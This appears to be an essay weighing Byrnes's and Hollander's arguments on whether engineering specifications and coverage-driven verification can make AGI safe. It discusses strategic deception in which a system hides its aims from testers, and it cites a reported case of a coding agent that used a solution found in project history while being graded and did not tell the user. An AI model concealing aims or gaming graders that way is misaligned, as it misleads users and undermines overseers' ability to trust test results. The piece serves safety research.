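Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had argued for engineering methods some years earlier, in two Twitter posts that Byrnes (2026) quotes in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* In 2021 he called the wholesale rejection of safety practices from other fields one of the dumbest mistakes smart people had ever made. In 2022 he urged researchers to "actually write a damn specification", which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area of use. The behaviour documents that AI companies now publish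 partly fit this description, but they mostly lack the error rates.

Byrnes worked for about five years as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. He admires such work but doesn't claim to be an expert in it. His colleagues knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They understood each device well enough to predict test results numerically, so any mismatch would reveal something they had overlooked. The sensor package worked the first time, although nobody could have rehearsed the flight.

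He objects that nobody can meet the first of these conditions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do what the most capable people do. An obvious use for AGI would be to found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have written a specification for that job in 1994, because much of it, including the modern cloud computing business, had yet to be invented. AGI would be valuable because it could work out what to do when nobody else knew.

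One could reply that a specification only has to state what the system must not do, such as break the law. A reader of Byrnes's essay proposed Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis for this reason. Byrnes answers that a capable system that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. He argues that a system that obeys the spirit needs only one rule, "Don't do bad things", and that getting it to follow a 300-page version would be no easier.

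The first half of this answer is convincing, but the second half leaves out other uses of written rules, such as settling disputed values and giving testers something to check. Hollander jokes that a list of requirements is always incomplete unless it includes "never do anything bad", but a tester can do very little with that requirement. Byrnes is still right that better wording doesn't make a system more likely to obey.

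Byrnes's other objection is that developers can safely test a system only where it can't do much harm. They most need to know how it will behave once many copies are working around the world, inventing new technology, with a chance to take power that people could never get back. That situation would differ greatly from any safe test, and developers would not get a second attempt.

In the terms of Hollander's method, this situation is an empty cell that nobody can safely fill. Engineers know what serious illness looks like, so they can build realistic cases of a seriously ill patient with no doctor. They can't do the same for a world that AI systems have already changed, and a capable system might recognize an imitation.

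### Reliable parts and unfamiliar conditions

Another reader objected that Byrnes was asking too much of engineering. Making a car reliable is worth doing even though it doesn't solve every problem that cars cause. The reader argued that developers could similarly aim for 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack, and that this could be a large part of the solution.

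If a job has 10,000 steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, a system that gets 99.9% of steps right will almost never finish the job correctly. At 99.99%, it will succeed about 37% of the time.

Byrnes agrees that this would be better than nothing, but compares it to testing a car on a dry, warm indoor track at less than 10 kilometres per hour. A car that works 99.99% of the time there might work 10% of the time, or never, at high speed in cold rain. He uses "reliability" for working consistently in familiar conditions and "robustness" for continuing to work in harsher ones, and thinks that language models have much more reliability than robustness. His evidence is that users could still trick every model into breaking its rules after years of work to prevent it.

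Byrnes argues that engineers need to understand how a system works before they can trust it outside the conditions in which they tested it. Coverage-driven verification gives little help with this because it treats a neural network mostly as a black box. It does let engineers test a wider range of conditions, by adding dimensions such as rain, speed and cold. Hollander also recommends testing just outside the intended conditions, such as in snow for a car that is not supposed to drive in snow. This works for Byrnes's example of a car, because engineers already know about rain and snow, but not for his example of an AGI, which may face conditions that nobody has thought to test.

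Hollander tests his own ideas on much the same case, an AI chief executive. He suggests simulating months of business with competitors, regulators and a board, and verifying the system separately for each kind of business, such as restaurants or vending machines. He says the hardest problem may be that new dimensions never stop appearing. Separate verification would not have helped much with Amazon, which moved into a kind of business that did not exist when it started.

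Hollander's earlier proposal, in Foretellix's *The V&V method*, avoids some of this difficulty because it applies specifications to machines whose jobs people can describe. People ask an AGI to build and verify a limited machine for a job, such as a self-driving car, rather than do the job itself, and humans decide whether to use the machine. The machine can't substantially improve itself, and every new version must pass verification again. But Hollander accepts that some jobs can't be separated from the AGI in this way, that competition may push developers to skip steps, and that nobody knows how to make the AGI keep to the process.

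### Strategic deception and specifications of motive

Hollander and Byrnes agree on more than their starting points suggest. Hollander excludes strategic deception, in which a system recognises that people are testing it and hides an aim of its own. Coverage-driven verification relies on behaviour in tests being a fair sample of behaviour in use, which it is not for a deceptive system. Tests could fill every cell in the table without finding a failure, and the system could still be dangerous. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests must allow for this possibility to remain informative about how AI systems behave in use.

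Some milder concealment has already occurred. Hollander cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude Fable 5, in which a coding agent found a finished solution in the project's history, recognised that it was being graded, and used the solution without telling the user. The report also stated that Anthropic's automated monitoring had found no long-term strategic deception.

When asked why he calls his method practical if it can't stop a scheming system, Hollander (2025) replied that it automatically catches most of the milder tricks. It also leaves records that make surprise inspections easy, so a deceptive system would run a constant risk of exposure. In 2026 he added that removing ordinary errors makes the remaining evidence easier to interpret. Strange behaviour then has fewer innocent explanations. But the same tests still can't rule out deception when they stop finding faults, because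 the system may be safe enough, the testers may have run out of useful ideas, or the system may be deceiving them.

This exclusion makes Hollander's main claim less important. He may be right that most misalignment seen today resembles ordinary bugs, but he also writes that strategic deception may account for most of the risk.

Byrnes still sees a role for specifications. He regards the practices of high-reliability engineering as the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and says researchers must find some way to apply them. He suggests that the specification and tests might cover the system's motives or disposition instead of its actions, but he doesn't know what that would look like. Anthropic's constitution is perhaps the nearest existing example of such a specification.

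Hollander thinks such a document makes his kind of testing more necessary. A statement that a model should have good character does not mention price-fixing, so somebody has to test whether the training carried over to that case. Motives are also harder to test than actions, because a system that cares about patients and one that cares about impressing doctors could behave identically in all 1,000 training cases in the table.

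### The premises that decide the dispute

Much depends on what kind of AI system people build. Engineers can describe the conditions that a system with a limited job will face, and Hollander's method has a long record with such systems. Byrnes expects enormous economic pressure to build AI that runs companies for years without supervision. For those systems, Hollander's own account of the unsolved problems mostly supports Byrnes.

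The two also differ over whether developers can learn from failures. Coverage-driven verification improves as people find and correct faults, which is reasonable when each fault does limited damage. Byrnes denies that developers will be able to run unlimited, harmless tests of the real situation, though he doesn't dispute that trial and error would work if they could. He thinks gradual progress won't change this, because at some point the systems will have opportunities that no earlier version had.

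Hollander's belief that a system has to learn deception gradually during training is the premise researchers can most easily test. If it is correct, some versions saved earlier in training should deceive clumsily. Engineers could compare how each version behaves in matched scenarios that differ only in whether anyone seems to be watching. If deception instead appears suddenly, once a model is capable enough to infer that hiding its aims would help achieve them, the earlier versions would show no sign of it.

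Hollander has outlined an experiment in which researchers would leave a known gap in a model's supervision during training, close the easy ways of exploiting it one by one, and see whether their tests detected concealment as it formed. He warns that the model might only learn to recognise the artificial signs of supervision, in which case researchers would learn little about deception in real use.
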